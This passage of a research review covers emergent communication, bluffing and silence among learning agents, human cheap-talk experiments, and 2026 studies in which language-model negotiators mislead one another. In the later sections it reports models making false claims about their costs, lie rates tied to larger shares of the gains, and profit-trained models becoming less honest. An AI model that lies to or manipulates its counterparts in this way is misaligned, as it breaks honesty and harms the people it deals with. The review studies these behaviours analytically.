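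In the second game, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure in a set of tunnels but can never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for it. The table shows the share of 50 training runs in which the agents scored well enough to suggest useful communication.

| Extra training signal | Digit game | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| For listeners | 88% | 64% |
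| For speakers | 98% | 84% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

Both agents always shared the reward, so none of the silence in the first row was strategic. In the digit game, every pair trained without help finished at 10%, which a listener can achieve alone. Anyone who saw only those 50 runs might have concluded that the agents had nothing to gain from talking.

The order in which the agents improved also fits the account of the trap. During training, Eccles and colleagues measured how much each agent could gain by using the channel as well as possible with its current partner. The listener's potential gain rose first when they encouraged speakers to signal, and the speaker's rose first when they encouraged listeners to respond. In both cases, one agent's habit gave the other something to learn from, even if the habit itself was pointless.

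The signals did not guarantee a good code. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the agent that could see the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. Eccles and colleagues did not test games in which the agents' interests partly conflict, but they warn that the same encouragement could harm agents there, since an agent that has learned to signal or listen is easier to exploit through the channel.

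*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied agents with conflicting interests. Groups of five agents collected apples, each for its own score. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, they grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. Each agent could send the others one symbol at every step.

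When the researchers trained the messages on the sender's own score, the agents showed almost no sign of coordinating through them. The researchers then added an influence reward, which paid the speaker more the more its message changed the listener's likely actions. They measured this change by comparing the probability of each action after the message with its average probability across the messages the speaker might have sent. The reward raised the groups' total scores for most of training in both games. By the end, groups with the influence reward scored 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents without a message channel.

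Rewarding influence could teach agents to manipulate each other, but Jaques and colleagues argue that it wouldn't here, because the listener's actions were still trained only on its own score. A listener that gained nothing from messages would learn to ignore them, and the speaker would lose its influence. The evidence gives this some support. Across 100 combinations of settings and starting points for each game, agents more influenced by messages also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

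They acknowledge that this protection may depend on repeated interaction. A speaker that repeatedly misleads the same listeners loses its influence over them, but one that meets each listener only once doesn't face that risk. The listener's incentive also ensures only that messages help it on average, so an occasional profitable lie could survive among mostly useful messages.

These agents were no longer using cheap talk purely for their own benefit. In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of the network that wrote messages received only the influence reward and none from the game. The experiment therefore shows that self-interested listeners had something useful to learn from each other, and that agents trained on the game's score alone had not found it. It doesn't show that self-interested speakers would have chosen to share that information once they knew how.

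The influence reward doesn't work in every game either. When Eccles and colleagues tried it in the digit game, none of 50 runs succeeded, and it made no significant difference in Treasure Hunt. They suggest that the reward encourages the speaker to send whichever symbol influences the listener most, rather than different symbols for different digits.

### Informative-looking messages that change nothing

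The opposite mistake is to see communication where there is none. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games where each agent picks an action and both agents' scores depend on the two actions together. The scoring changed at random every round, and the agents exchanged messages before acting. One agent's messages clearly predicted its next action, as if it had learned to announce its plans.

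The researchers then replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the partner, throughout training. The agents' original messages still revealed about as much about their next actions, even though the partner never received them. In the smallest games, the researchers' measure of how much a message reveals about the sender's next action was 0.202 normally and 0.198 with scrambled messages.

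The cause was the network's design, in which the same layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, and some of that sorting carried over into the messages. The score was 0.171 even when the part that produced messages received no training. It fell to 0.028 when Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions.

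The researchers also changed messages during test games to see whether the partner would act differently. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the change had almost no effect. The partner could already see both agents' possible scores, and could use them to predict the other's move about as well without the message as with it. The messages had nothing to add, so these agents had neither withheld information nor failed to learn a useful code.

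The 2018 agents also produced messages, proposals and acceptances from shared layers, so information about an agent's values could have leaked into its messages in the same way. Recovering the speaker's values from the prosocial pairs' messages therefore doesn't by itself prove that they communicated. Their rise from 0.95 to 0.99 when the message channel opened is better evidence, since Lowe and colleagues consider a gain from adding a channel a strong sign of communication. Leakage makes it a little more surprising that the self-interested pairs' messages revealed so little. Their proposals could explain this, because an agent that always asks for everything doesn't need its shared layers to distinguish different sets of values.

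Lowe and colleagues also gave agents a memory of the previous five rounds. Messages again predicted actions even when scrambled. So memory alone didn't make the talk useful in their games, although Cao and colleagues had hoped it would make cheap talk more credible in theirs.

### Self-interested agents can learn to talk

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the conflict of interest between a sender and a receiver. The sender sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses a point on a circle. Each agent wants the point to be close to its own target, and the angle between the two targets sets the level of conflict. At 0 degrees, the agents want the same point. At 180 degrees, their targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so moving the point closer to one target moves it away from the other by the same amount.

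The researchers trained agents at seven levels of conflict. Self-interested agents did communicate when their interests overlapped enough. They transferred less information as the conflict grew, and a negligible amount when it reached around 120 degrees.

Simple geometry suggests why communication should disappear when the targets are about 90 degrees apart. A receiver that learns nothing misses any target by 90 degrees on average. If it learned exactly where both targets were and acted only for itself, it would hit its own, and the sender would miss by the angle between them. With targets 60 degrees apart, the sender would miss by 60 degrees instead of 90, so it does better by being understood than by babbling. With targets 120 degrees apart, it does worse. Aiming at the midpoint would then leave each agent only 60 degrees off, but once the receiver knew where the targets were, nothing would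 stop it from aiming at its own.

Strategic silence would produce a gradual decline like this one. A learning failure unrelated to conflict would have affected all seven levels alike. But conflict can also weaken the signal the agents learn from, so even this experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication, which leaves both agents better off than they would be without messages, from manipulation, in which one agent gains at the other's expense. If the agents' targets were 120 degrees apart, a sender that tricked the receiver into choosing the sender's target would have no error, while the receiver would be off by 120 degrees, worse than the 90 it would average by guessing. The messages would depend on what the sender knew and change what the receiver did, so they would count as both positive signaling and positive listening,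 and only the agents' separate scores would reveal the manipulation.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the 2018 negotiation game. They could not reproduce the original result for self-interested agents with messages alone, and they argue that agents in this game specifically learned to communicate ineffectively. On that view, the channel was empty because of the agents' incentives, not because training had gone wrong. They conclude that both agents must benefit from communication for it to emerge in this setting. After they changed the rules slightly, competitive agents did learn to communicate.

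This is the most direct evidence against the idea that self-interested agents cannot develop a language. It also fits the argument about hidden proposals. It doesn't show why messages added nothing when the self-interested agents could also see proposals, because both agents might have benefited from talking in that condition.

### Codes that settle and codes that keep changing

Two economics studies used much simpler learners, whose behavior is easier to compare with theory. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two programs play Crawford and Sobel's sender–receiver game. Each program used a table of how well each choice had worked, rather than a neural network, and kept no record of individual rounds. Both learned at the same time, for up to ten million rounds.

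The two programs settled on equilibria in which the messages carried substantial information, though less as the bias grew. At intermediate levels of bias, the messages carried as much information as in the most informative equilibrium possible or the next most informative one. Condorelli and Furlan's result shows that self-interested learners without memory can learn to communicate, at least when the receiver needs the information and the code is small enough to learn from a table.

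In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) had only the sender learn by trial and error. The receiver always knew the sender's current strategy and chose the best response to it. When the two had the same interests, the sender could start with completely uninformative messages and still learn a code. In the main setup, any stable outcome captured at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. The receiver's immediate response to even a weak signal gave the sender a reason to strengthen it, an incentive that is missing when both agents are just starting to learn.

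When the sender was biased, the messages never settled. In simulations, the sender used a single message for all the highest values. Below that range, it was almost completely honest at any moment, but it would exaggerate by one step, the receiver would correct for this, and the sender would exaggerate again. Both agents did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's theory.

That result qualifies a claim in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which calls the theory's ceiling on how detailed messages can be "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". The limit applies to equilibria, and learners that keep changing how they use messages are not at an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' simulated senders passed more information than any equilibrium allows. Researchers can therefore infer less from a conflict of interest about what learning agents will say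 than the theory alone suggests.

### Checks for a new experiment

A researcher who found a silent channel between self-interested agents could try to explain it as follows:

1. **Give the listener the truth.** Show each agent its partner's real values and train the pair again. If their behavior doesn't change, the messages had nothing useful to convey, and there is no silence to explain.
2. **Share the reward.** Train prosocial pairs with exactly the same rules and channels, and report how many runs produce a code as well as the average score. If talk would help these pairs but they often stay silent, learning is part of the problem.
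3. **Start with a working code.** Take a pair that learned to talk while sharing a reward, then train each agent on its own score. If the code breaks down, the incentives are probably against it. If it survives, self-interested agents could have used it all along and had failed to find it.
4. **Help only at the beginning.** Add Eccles and colleagues' signals for speaking and listening early in training, then remove them. Talk that continues without them points to a learning failure.
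5. **Change the messages during play.** Send the listener a different message from the agents' usual repertoire and see whether it acts differently. Simply blanking the channel can mislead, as Lowe and colleagues warn, because unfamiliar input may disrupt a network that had learned nothing from the messages. In Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues replaced the speaker's messages with the symbol for one tunnel, and the partner in a typical run reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101. Where interests conflict, the researcher should also compare each agent's score with what it gets without a channel, since a listener that responds to messages may be responding to its own cost.

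## Why did one kind of agent bluff while the other said nothing?

Both kinds of agent were rewarded only for their own scores, so self-interest cannot explain why one asked for items it did not want while the other repeated a single symbol. A simple explanation is that a message can mislead a listener only if it already means something to that listener, and misleading keeps working only if the listener cannot learn to distrust it. Both conditions held for the 2017 agents, which had learned English from human dialogues and trained against a frozen partner. The 2018 agents started with meaningless symbols, and their partners kept adapting throughout training.

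The two experiments cannot test this explanation on their own, because they differ in other ways too.

| | 2017 agents | 2018 self-interested agents with messages alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at the start of training | English, learned from people | Symbols with no meaning |
| Training partner | Frozen | Learning at the same time |
| What a message could change | The split that the partner agreed to | Only whether the partner accepted a split it could not see |
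| Planning ahead | In some systems, including the strongest | None |
| Result | Some requests for worthless items, later given up | Messages that carried almost no information |

Lewis and colleagues tried letting both copies of their network learn, which might have shown whether feints persist against a partner that adapts. But the English broke down in those runs, so the words lost their usual meaning at the same time as the partner became able to learn.

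Cao and colleagues' games with visible proposals come closer to a test, because offers had a clear meaning from the start while the partner was still learning. The agents opened with demands well above what they finally got, so an adapting partner did not stop inflated demands. However, their offers were binding, and asking for more of what one values is ordinary haggling, not feigned interest.

### How many partners must believe a feint?

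Whether a feint pays depends on how many partners fall for it and on what the others do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pool holds two hats worth five points each to an agent and several books worth nothing to it. If the agent honestly asks for both hats, it gets them 40% of the time, and otherwise each side takes one. Honest play therefore averages

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

The agent could instead demand the books as well, then give them up in exchange for both hats. Partners who believe that it wanted the books accept, and it scores 10. Of those who don't believe it, 30% walk away and the rest settle for one hat each, so a failed feint averages 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If a share p of partners believe the feint, it beats honesty when

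10p + 3.5(1 − p) > 7

This requires p to be above 3.5/6.5, or about 54%. The threshold rises if more of the disbelieving partners walk away.

| Disbelieving partners who walk away | Share of partners who must believe the feint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% |

Now suppose a frozen partner falls for the feint 80% of the time. The feint averages 8.7 points throughout training, compared with 7 for honesty. A partner that can learn might fall for the feint ten percentage points less often after each round of training in which the agent feints. The feint's average would then drop to 8.05, 7.4 and, after the third round, 6.75, which is lower than the average for honesty.

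This doesn't necessarily end in silence. Once the agent becomes honest, its partner has a reason to trust it again, which makes the feint profitable again. The partner also can't tell a feint from a real concession in the item-division game, because the agents' values stay hidden from each other. It could learn only from its own scores that giving in to such demands earns less than holding out.

A frozen partner doesn't automatically make feints worthwhile either. He et al. found that their version of the imitation network often agreed after a few turns of insistence, and a partner like that may also give in to honest requests. If honest requests for both hats succeeded 80% of the time, they would average 9 points, and a feint would need 85% of partners to believe it to match that. The agent might then do just as well by repeating that it needs the hats.

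### Models with credulous listeners

Economists have studied lying by assuming that some listeners take messages at face value. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. The slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give payoffs for a simplified version. If the Germans defend where the Allies attack, the Germans gain 1 and the Allies lose 1. If the Germans defend the other place, the Allies gain 2 for attacking Calais, which is closer to England, or 1 for attacking Normandy, and the Germans lose the same amount.

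Since each side gains only what the other loses, a fully rational German commander would ignore anything the Allies announced. The Allies' best plan would then be to choose their target at random, with a 40% chance of attacking Calais, for an average score of 0.2. But a commander who believes a false announcement defends the wrong place, and the Allies then score at least 1. Lying is therefore worthwhile only because the commander might believe the lie.

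Crawford's model mixes fully rational players with simpler ones. Some simpler senders always tell the truth and others always lie, while some simpler listeners always believe what they hear and others always assume the opposite. Crawford finds that in some leading cases, rational players exploit the simpler ones without falling for lies themselves. The listeners who always believe resemble the frozen partner because they never learn from their losses.

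Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, suggest that listeners may stay credulous because they have learned to trust words in situations where trust usually benefits them. The frozen partner could be credulous for a similar reason, since it learned its responses from dialogues between people who were generally honest.

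The survey also describes a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), who added naive listeners to Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender wants the listener to overestimate a number by b. Naive listeners believe whatever number the sender names, while sophisticated ones know how much senders exaggerate and subtract that amount. If the range of possible numbers has no upper limit, the outcome is "language inflation", in which every sender names too high a number, sophisticated listeners still work out the true one, and naive listeners overestimate it.

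The squared-error payoffs from Crawford and Sobel's standard example show how large the exaggeration can get. Let n be the share of naive listeners and e the exaggeration. Raising the claim a little pushes naive listeners further above the sender's ideal and brings sophisticated ones closer to it. For a sender well above the bottom of the range, these effects balance when

n(e − b) = (1 − n)b

which gives e = b/n. If everyone is naive, the sender exaggerates by exactly b and gets what it wants. If half of the listeners are naive, it exaggerates by 2b, and if one in ten is, by 10b. With fewer than half naive, the sender does worse than if it always told the truth and everyone expected that, but it cannot stop exaggerating alone, because sophisticated listeners would still subtract the usual amount.

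In this model, distrust makes the claims larger, but they stay informative as long as senders can always name a higher number. If there is a maximum, many senders will make the same highest claim, and listeners can no longer tell them apart.

### Do people say more or less than theory predicts?

People playing cheap-talk games can use words with ordinary meanings, and they can learn to distrust each other. Later accounts disagree about the result of the best-known experiment of this kind, by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang. Condorelli and Furlan cite it for "slight under-communication" compared with the most informative equilibrium, while Blume, Lai and Lim cite it for the opposite. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), the published version, reports in its abstract that people "consistently overcommunicate".

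The detailed results in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, an earlier version by Cai and Wang (2003), explain the disagreement. Students in Los Angeles played in pairs, never with the same partner twice. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher by d. Complete honesty was an equilibrium when d was 0.5, but babbling was the only equilibrium when d was 4.

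The table gives the correlations that Cai and Wang observed in their main sessions, with the values for the most informative equilibrium in brackets.

| Conflict d | Secret number and message | Message and receiver's choice | Secret number and receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.88 (1.00) |
| 1.2 | 0.90 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.83 (0.87) |
| 2 | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.71) |
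| 4 | 0.39 (0.00) | 0.54 (0.00) | 0.21 (0.00) |

Senders revealed more than theory predicts, and receivers relied on them more, except at the lowest level of conflict, where theory already predicts full honesty. But at the two middle levels, receivers' choices matched the truth slightly less well than predicted. Cai and Wang attribute this to mismatches, such as when a trusting receiver was paired with a lying sender.

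The shortfall in the choices is also the weaker finding. At d = 1.2 it was too small to be statistically significant. In a further session with slightly different payoffs, the correlation between the secret number and the choice was higher than predicted at both middle levels.

Later experiments have repeatedly found overcommunication. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it among people in Taiwan. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, summarize 25 years of such experiments and conclude that people share less as their interests diverge, but that there is little or no support for the predicted equilibrium.

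One reason may be that people reason only a few steps from honesty. A simple sender tells the truth, a cleverer one exaggerates to exploit receivers who believe it, and a still cleverer one allows for receivers who expect exaggeration. Lafky, Lai and Lim point out that each step removes only some of the honesty, whereas reasoning all the way to an equilibrium would remove its influence completely. People may also dislike lying. An eye-tracking experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, which the survey describes, found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, though either guilt or mental effort could cause this.

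### Lies that paid without many believers

At the highest level of conflict in Cai and Wang's experiment, senders gained by lying. More than half of the messages, 332 of 580, were "9", the largest number available. Receivers who saw it chose 6.6 on average, although the secret number in those rounds averaged 6.0. Senders earned 36.9 points per round, compared with 29.5 in the babbling equilibrium, where receivers ignore every message and choose 5. Receivers earned 65.8, less than the 71.6 they would have averaged in that equilibrium.

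In one session that Cai and Wang examined closely, 32 people played 31 rounds at this level of conflict. Given how the receivers behaved, a sender who always told the truth would have averaged 22.8 points, and one who always sent "9" would have averaged 48.7. Yet only three of the 32 participants consistently believed the messages they received.

This seems to conflict with the hats example, where most partners had to believe the feint. The two cases differ in what happens when a lie fails. A receiver in Cai and Wang's game could not walk away, and a sender whom the receiver ignored still averaged 29.5 points, more than an honest sender could expect, so a lie could beat the truth without being believed. In bargaining, a partner who can refuse a deal can leave the bluffer worse off when a feint fails.

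After every round, both players also saw the secret number, so receivers had much better evidence of lying than the 2017 agents' partners did. They still showed no clear sign of learning. The correlation between messages and receivers' choices was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Each person met a new partner every round and saw only their own results, which may have slowed learning.

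### When people do learn to distrust

People seem to become more guarded when they can learn more. In Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001), participants played 60 rounds, met each opponent about ten times and saw how senders across the whole group had behaved. According to Cai and Wang, senders in that experiment revealed themselves less often over time and receivers became less gullible.

Even so, some talk remained useful. In the version with the most conflict, one type of sender wanted to identify itself and another sometimes wanted to imitate it. The first type, which had reason to be honest, still got its favorite outcome every time in the last five of 40 rounds, although no equilibrium allows this. Blume, Lai and Lim also report "sucker behavior", in which receivers kept following recommendations that were against their interests.

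*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) gives a clearer example of distrust undoing communication. Two senders with private biases each sent a number to one receiver, who did well by averaging the two. Over time the senders exaggerated more and communication broke down. Minozzi and Woon found that models of limited reasoning or of learning from experience explain only part of this. According to the survey, both kinds predict much more exaggeration than people showed.

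An earlier experiment by Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998) tested the other half of the explanation, that messages must already mean something. Senders and receivers had the same interests and two messages with no agreed meaning. Receivers chose the right action 48% of the time in the first round, about the rate expected from guessing, and 95% of the time in the twentieth. Everyone could see which messages other senders had used, which gave them something to copy.

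In the 2001 experiment, the groups played twenty rounds in which their interests matched before playing games with some conflict. They communicated in these later games whether or not the messages had a meaning at the start, although they conveyed information more clearly when the messages did. So symbols that start without meaning can acquire it, and people can keep using a code they have already learned when their interests conflict somewhat.

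### Exaggerated prices that still inform

In bargaining, a false claim can also ruin a good deal. The pairs studied by Valley and colleagues beat the theoretical limit by talking first. They did so mainly by closing deals in which there was little to gain, according to *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk* (Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra, 2023).

Onderstal and colleagues tested a more limited kind of talk. A seller had a private cost between 0 and 100,000 units of play money, and a buyer had a private value between 50,000 and 150,000. Some sellers could make a nonbinding price request before the buyer made a single bid. In equilibrium, the buyer learns nothing from this request because every seller would like a higher bid.

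In the experiment, sellers with higher costs asked for more, and buyers took this into account. When the possible gain from a deal was below 20,000, requests raised the share of pairs who reached a deal from about 19% to 36%. The overall rate rose only from 68.0% to 69.5%, because pairs with more to gain usually reached a deal anyway. When two buyers competed for the same item, requests revealed less about costs and had less influence on bids.

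People also gain from false claims in the short run. Onderstal and colleagues describe an experiment by Croson and colleagues (2003) in which lies and empty threats initially brought better offers from the other side. Human bargaining therefore doesn't divide sharply into bluffing and silence. People mislead each other but also share enough truth to close deals they would otherwise miss.

### When both sides learn from nothing

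The learning programs in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations resembled the 2018 agents more than people did, because they lacked the honesty and shared language that people bring to the laboratory. Their messages started without meaning, each program learned from its own payoff, and the listener adapted throughout. If these conditions were enough to produce silence, the programs' messages should have stayed uninformative.

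The sender observed one of six values between 0 and 1 and chose one of six messages, and the receiver then chose one of eleven actions. Condorelli and Furlan tested 101 levels of sender bias from 0 to 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations at each. The programs experimented often at first and less as training went on, and a pair's behavior typically stabilized in fewer than a million rounds.

The programs' messages stayed informative up to a bias of about 0.3, above which babbling was the only equilibrium in this version of the game. From 0.1 upward, the results closely matched the most informative equilibrium or the next one. Below 0.1, full honesty was an equilibrium, but the pairs reached it only when the bias was almost zero. The results came closer to the best equilibrium when the researchers made the programs experiment for longer.

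These results count against the part of the explanation that covers silence, because they show that symbols without built-in meaning and an adapting listener cannot be enough to keep self-interested agents quiet. The receiver here had a use for the sender's information, unlike the listeners in the 2018 games with hidden proposals, and the code was much easier to learn because it had only six messages.

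One of Condorelli and Furlan's variations also casts doubt on the idea that adapting protects the receiver. When low values were more common than high ones, the receiver ended up with a lower payoff than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender ended up with a higher one. The researchers have no convincing explanation, but they suspect the cause was that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses to the same message.

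### Exaggeration that never settles

The hats example suggested that trust might collapse and recover repeatedly. Calvano and colleagues found such a cycle in biased senders facing a receiver that always gave the best response. They proved that the sender cannot settle on any equilibrium when its bias is above a small threshold, which is 0.025 if the sender can observe 21 different values. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle.

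The researchers compare the cycle to an escalator. A sender that observes a low value starts using the message for a slightly higher value. The receiver lowers its response to that message, so the sender starts using a higher message for the higher value too. Eventually the sender uses the lowest message only in rare random experiments, and the receiver treats it as meaningless and responds with a middling action. This response suits a sender that observes a value near the middle, so the message comes back into use with a new meaning, and the cycle continues.

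The messages stay informative because the sender changes them in small steps and the receiver always interprets their current meaning correctly. The receiver discounts each message by the right amount instead of ignoring them all.

Calvano and colleagues also tried adding a natural vocabulary, in which each value had an obvious message. They either imposed a small penalty for departing from it or assumed that some receivers took messages literally. The sender learned to use the natural words, but the overall pattern of communication stayed the same.

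The explanation therefore fits the bluffing better than the silence. The 2017 agents could use their inherited English to suggest an interest they didn't have, and their frozen partner could not learn to discount it, although no experiment has shown that these conditions caused the bluffing. The silence in 2018 needs a different explanation, and the hidden proposals provide one only for the games with messages alone.

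How quickly the receiver adapts may also matter. Calvano and colleagues suspect that talk would become less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender. The sender would keep adjusting to habits that the receiver had already changed, its claims could become more and more extreme, and the cycle might collapse into babbling. A frozen partner is the extreme case of a slow receiver, but because it never changes, a sender can settle on whatever trick works against it, so feints might be most stable there. Researchers could test this by training the 2017 agents against partners that learn at different speeds, while keeping everyone's English fixed, and counting the requests for worthless items.

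## Do language-model negotiators mislead each other, and does their talk help?

Language models already have the shared language that the 2018 agents lacked, so they can make a false claim without first learning a code. In 2026 several research teams had them bargain, mostly over the price of a single product. Some experiments measured honesty, some trained models to earn more, and a few tested whether talking or knowing a partner's preferences led to better deals.

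### Haggling over rice and bread

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two copies of the same model act as the buyer and seller of a cheap household product. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Only the prices were binding, so the messages were cheap talk.

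The researchers tested four conditions: both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's price knew the range it came from. Each of five models played 320 games, 80 in each condition, and at least 97.5% of the games in every condition ended in a deal.

GPT-5.2, which could see both reservation prices, then graded the transcripts on the honesty scale described earlier, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading claim, 2 is withholding information and 4 is the most open. The table shows how honest the informed agents were and what share of the gains from trade they got.

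| Model | Informed seller: honesty | Informed seller: share | Informed buyer: honesty | Informed buyer: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 28.7% | 1.02 | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28.1% | 1.01 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 32.7% | 1.16 | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 40.8% | 1.26 | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 41.7% | 1.23 | 34.5% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues write that the agents rarely lied outright and mostly misled or withheld. But they don't report how many games received each score, and an average of 1 could also come from equal numbers of lies and silences. When neither side was informed, the Opus 4.7 sellers averaged 0.96, which is possible only if some of them scored 0.

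One of those sellers could afford to sell its loaf of bread for as little as $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" and later that it couldn't go below $2.30, which became the final price. In another game, a GPT-5.2 seller told the buyer its true minimum for two pounds of bananas, $1.20, and still sold them for $1.55.

GPT-5.2 also rated how readily uninformed agents trusted what they heard, from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). The average ratings ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, or slightly trusting. These agents still got well over half of the gains, despite knowing less than their partners and being misled by them.

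### Why knowing less paid more

The paper gives two incompatible explanations for this result. In one passage, it claims that credulous uninformed agents made concessions that hurt them, but the uninformed agents took the larger share. Its conclusion gives the more plausible explanation that the informed side's false claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening offers did move it.

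A simple calculation shows how opening offers could have this effect. Suppose each agent opens with the best price the other side might accept, and they then meet halfway. In an average game over rice, the seller's reservation price is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. A seller that knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.55, but one that knows only the range might try $3.00.

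| Uninformed side | Seller opens at | Buyer opens at | Midpoint | Seller's share if they meet halfway | Seller's share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.55 | $1.65 | $2.10 | 50% | 43–50% |
| Buyer | $2.55 | $1.20 | $1.88 | 25% | 28–42% |
| Seller | $3.00 | $1.65 | $2.33 | 75% | 62–68% |
| Both | $3.00 | $1.20 | $2.10 | 50% | 46–60% |

The experiment's results, given as the range across the five models and all ten products, follow the same pattern. So does the bread seller's private plan, written before its first offer, to open "near the top of the buyer's prior range". If this account is right, an informed agent could have done better by opening as if it knew nothing, but the researchers did not test that.

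They call the result the opposite of what game theory predicts, because an informed party that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer should capture most of the gains. The prediction is less clear when both sides name prices at the same time. If both reservation prices are known, for example, any price between them can be an equilibrium in the last round, since an agent that asks for more than its partner offers gets nothing.

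### Does lying bring a larger share?

These games don't show that lying was useless. The informed agents differed from their partners in what they knew as well as in what they said, so the effect of a false claim can't be separated from the effect of a timid opening offer. Comparing the five models doesn't isolate the effect of lying either, because each model played only against itself. Whatever one copy gained, the other lost, so every model averaged about half of the gains however honest it was.

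In a rough comparison where neither side was informed, sellers scored 0.31 to 0.58 points lower than buyers for honesty in all five models. Sellers took the larger share in three models and the smaller share in the other two.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gains. They adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses, including a job offer, a price quote and a licensing deal, and had 13 models negotiate against one another. Model judges, which weren't told which model they were reading, looked for lies. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 34%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 32% and Grok 4 11%. Each one-unit increase in the gap between the two sides' lie rates was associated with an extra 3.23 percentage points of the gains.

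The size of that effect depends on what one unit means. Zhu and colleagues also report it as about 1.9 points per standard deviation, so a standard deviation must be about 0.59 units. If lying were scored as yes or no for each side, and each side lied in a little less than a quarter of negotiations, the difference between the two sides' scores would have about that standard deviation. One unit is therefore probably the difference between a negotiation in which only one side lied and one in which both or neither did. The liar would get roughly 53% instead of 50%.

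This is a correlation, and it could arise even if no lie was believed. A model that bargains hard may both demand more and lie more, and the demands alone could explain its results. A role that is easier to win from may also offer more chances to lie. Or the judges may have been quicker to see dishonesty in agents that bargained hard. Zhu and colleagues also had judges score each agent's reputation, and agents took about 1.8 points less for each standard deviation increase in reputation. Hard bargaining could explain both findings. Grok 4 got competitive results with few lies, so a model evidently doesn't have to lie to do well.

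The two studies may be compatible. The uninformed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' games finished 8 to 20 points above an even split, so a 3-point benefit from lying could easily have gone unnoticed. The studies' measures also differed, since one graded misleading claims and openness on a single scale while the other counted lies. Only *PieArena* paired models that differed much in how often they lied. To find out whether lying improves an agent's results, researchers could keep its offers the same and change only its claims, as Gratch and colleagues did when they tested the fixed-pie lie on people.

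How often models lie also depends on what they are negotiating. The model o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% when there were several issues to settle and 46.8% when there was only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies on claims nobody can check, such as costs, urgency and rival quotes. The difference also fits the theoretical finding that cheap talk is more credible when there are several issues to discuss. The games Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied were all about a single price.

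### Training a model on its own profit

In the second half of their study, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the agent's share of the gains from trade, or zero if there was no deal. For each scenario, the training procedure ran 16 negotiations and made the agent more likely to repeat its choices from the more profitable ones. They used two versions of this procedure, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update.

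They first trained one role at a time against a frozen copy of the original model, much as Lewis and colleagues had done in 2017. The trained agent was always the informed one. They then ran the trained and untrained versions on the same scenarios. The table shows how the results changed in the condition used for training, with price as a fraction of the gap between the two reservation prices.

| Trained role | Procedure | Change in price | Change in honesty score |
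|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Trained buyers and sellers both got much better prices, and both scored lower for honesty. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so untrained buyers that had previously captured 63% of the gains lost money on average, although they could have refused the deals. The seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

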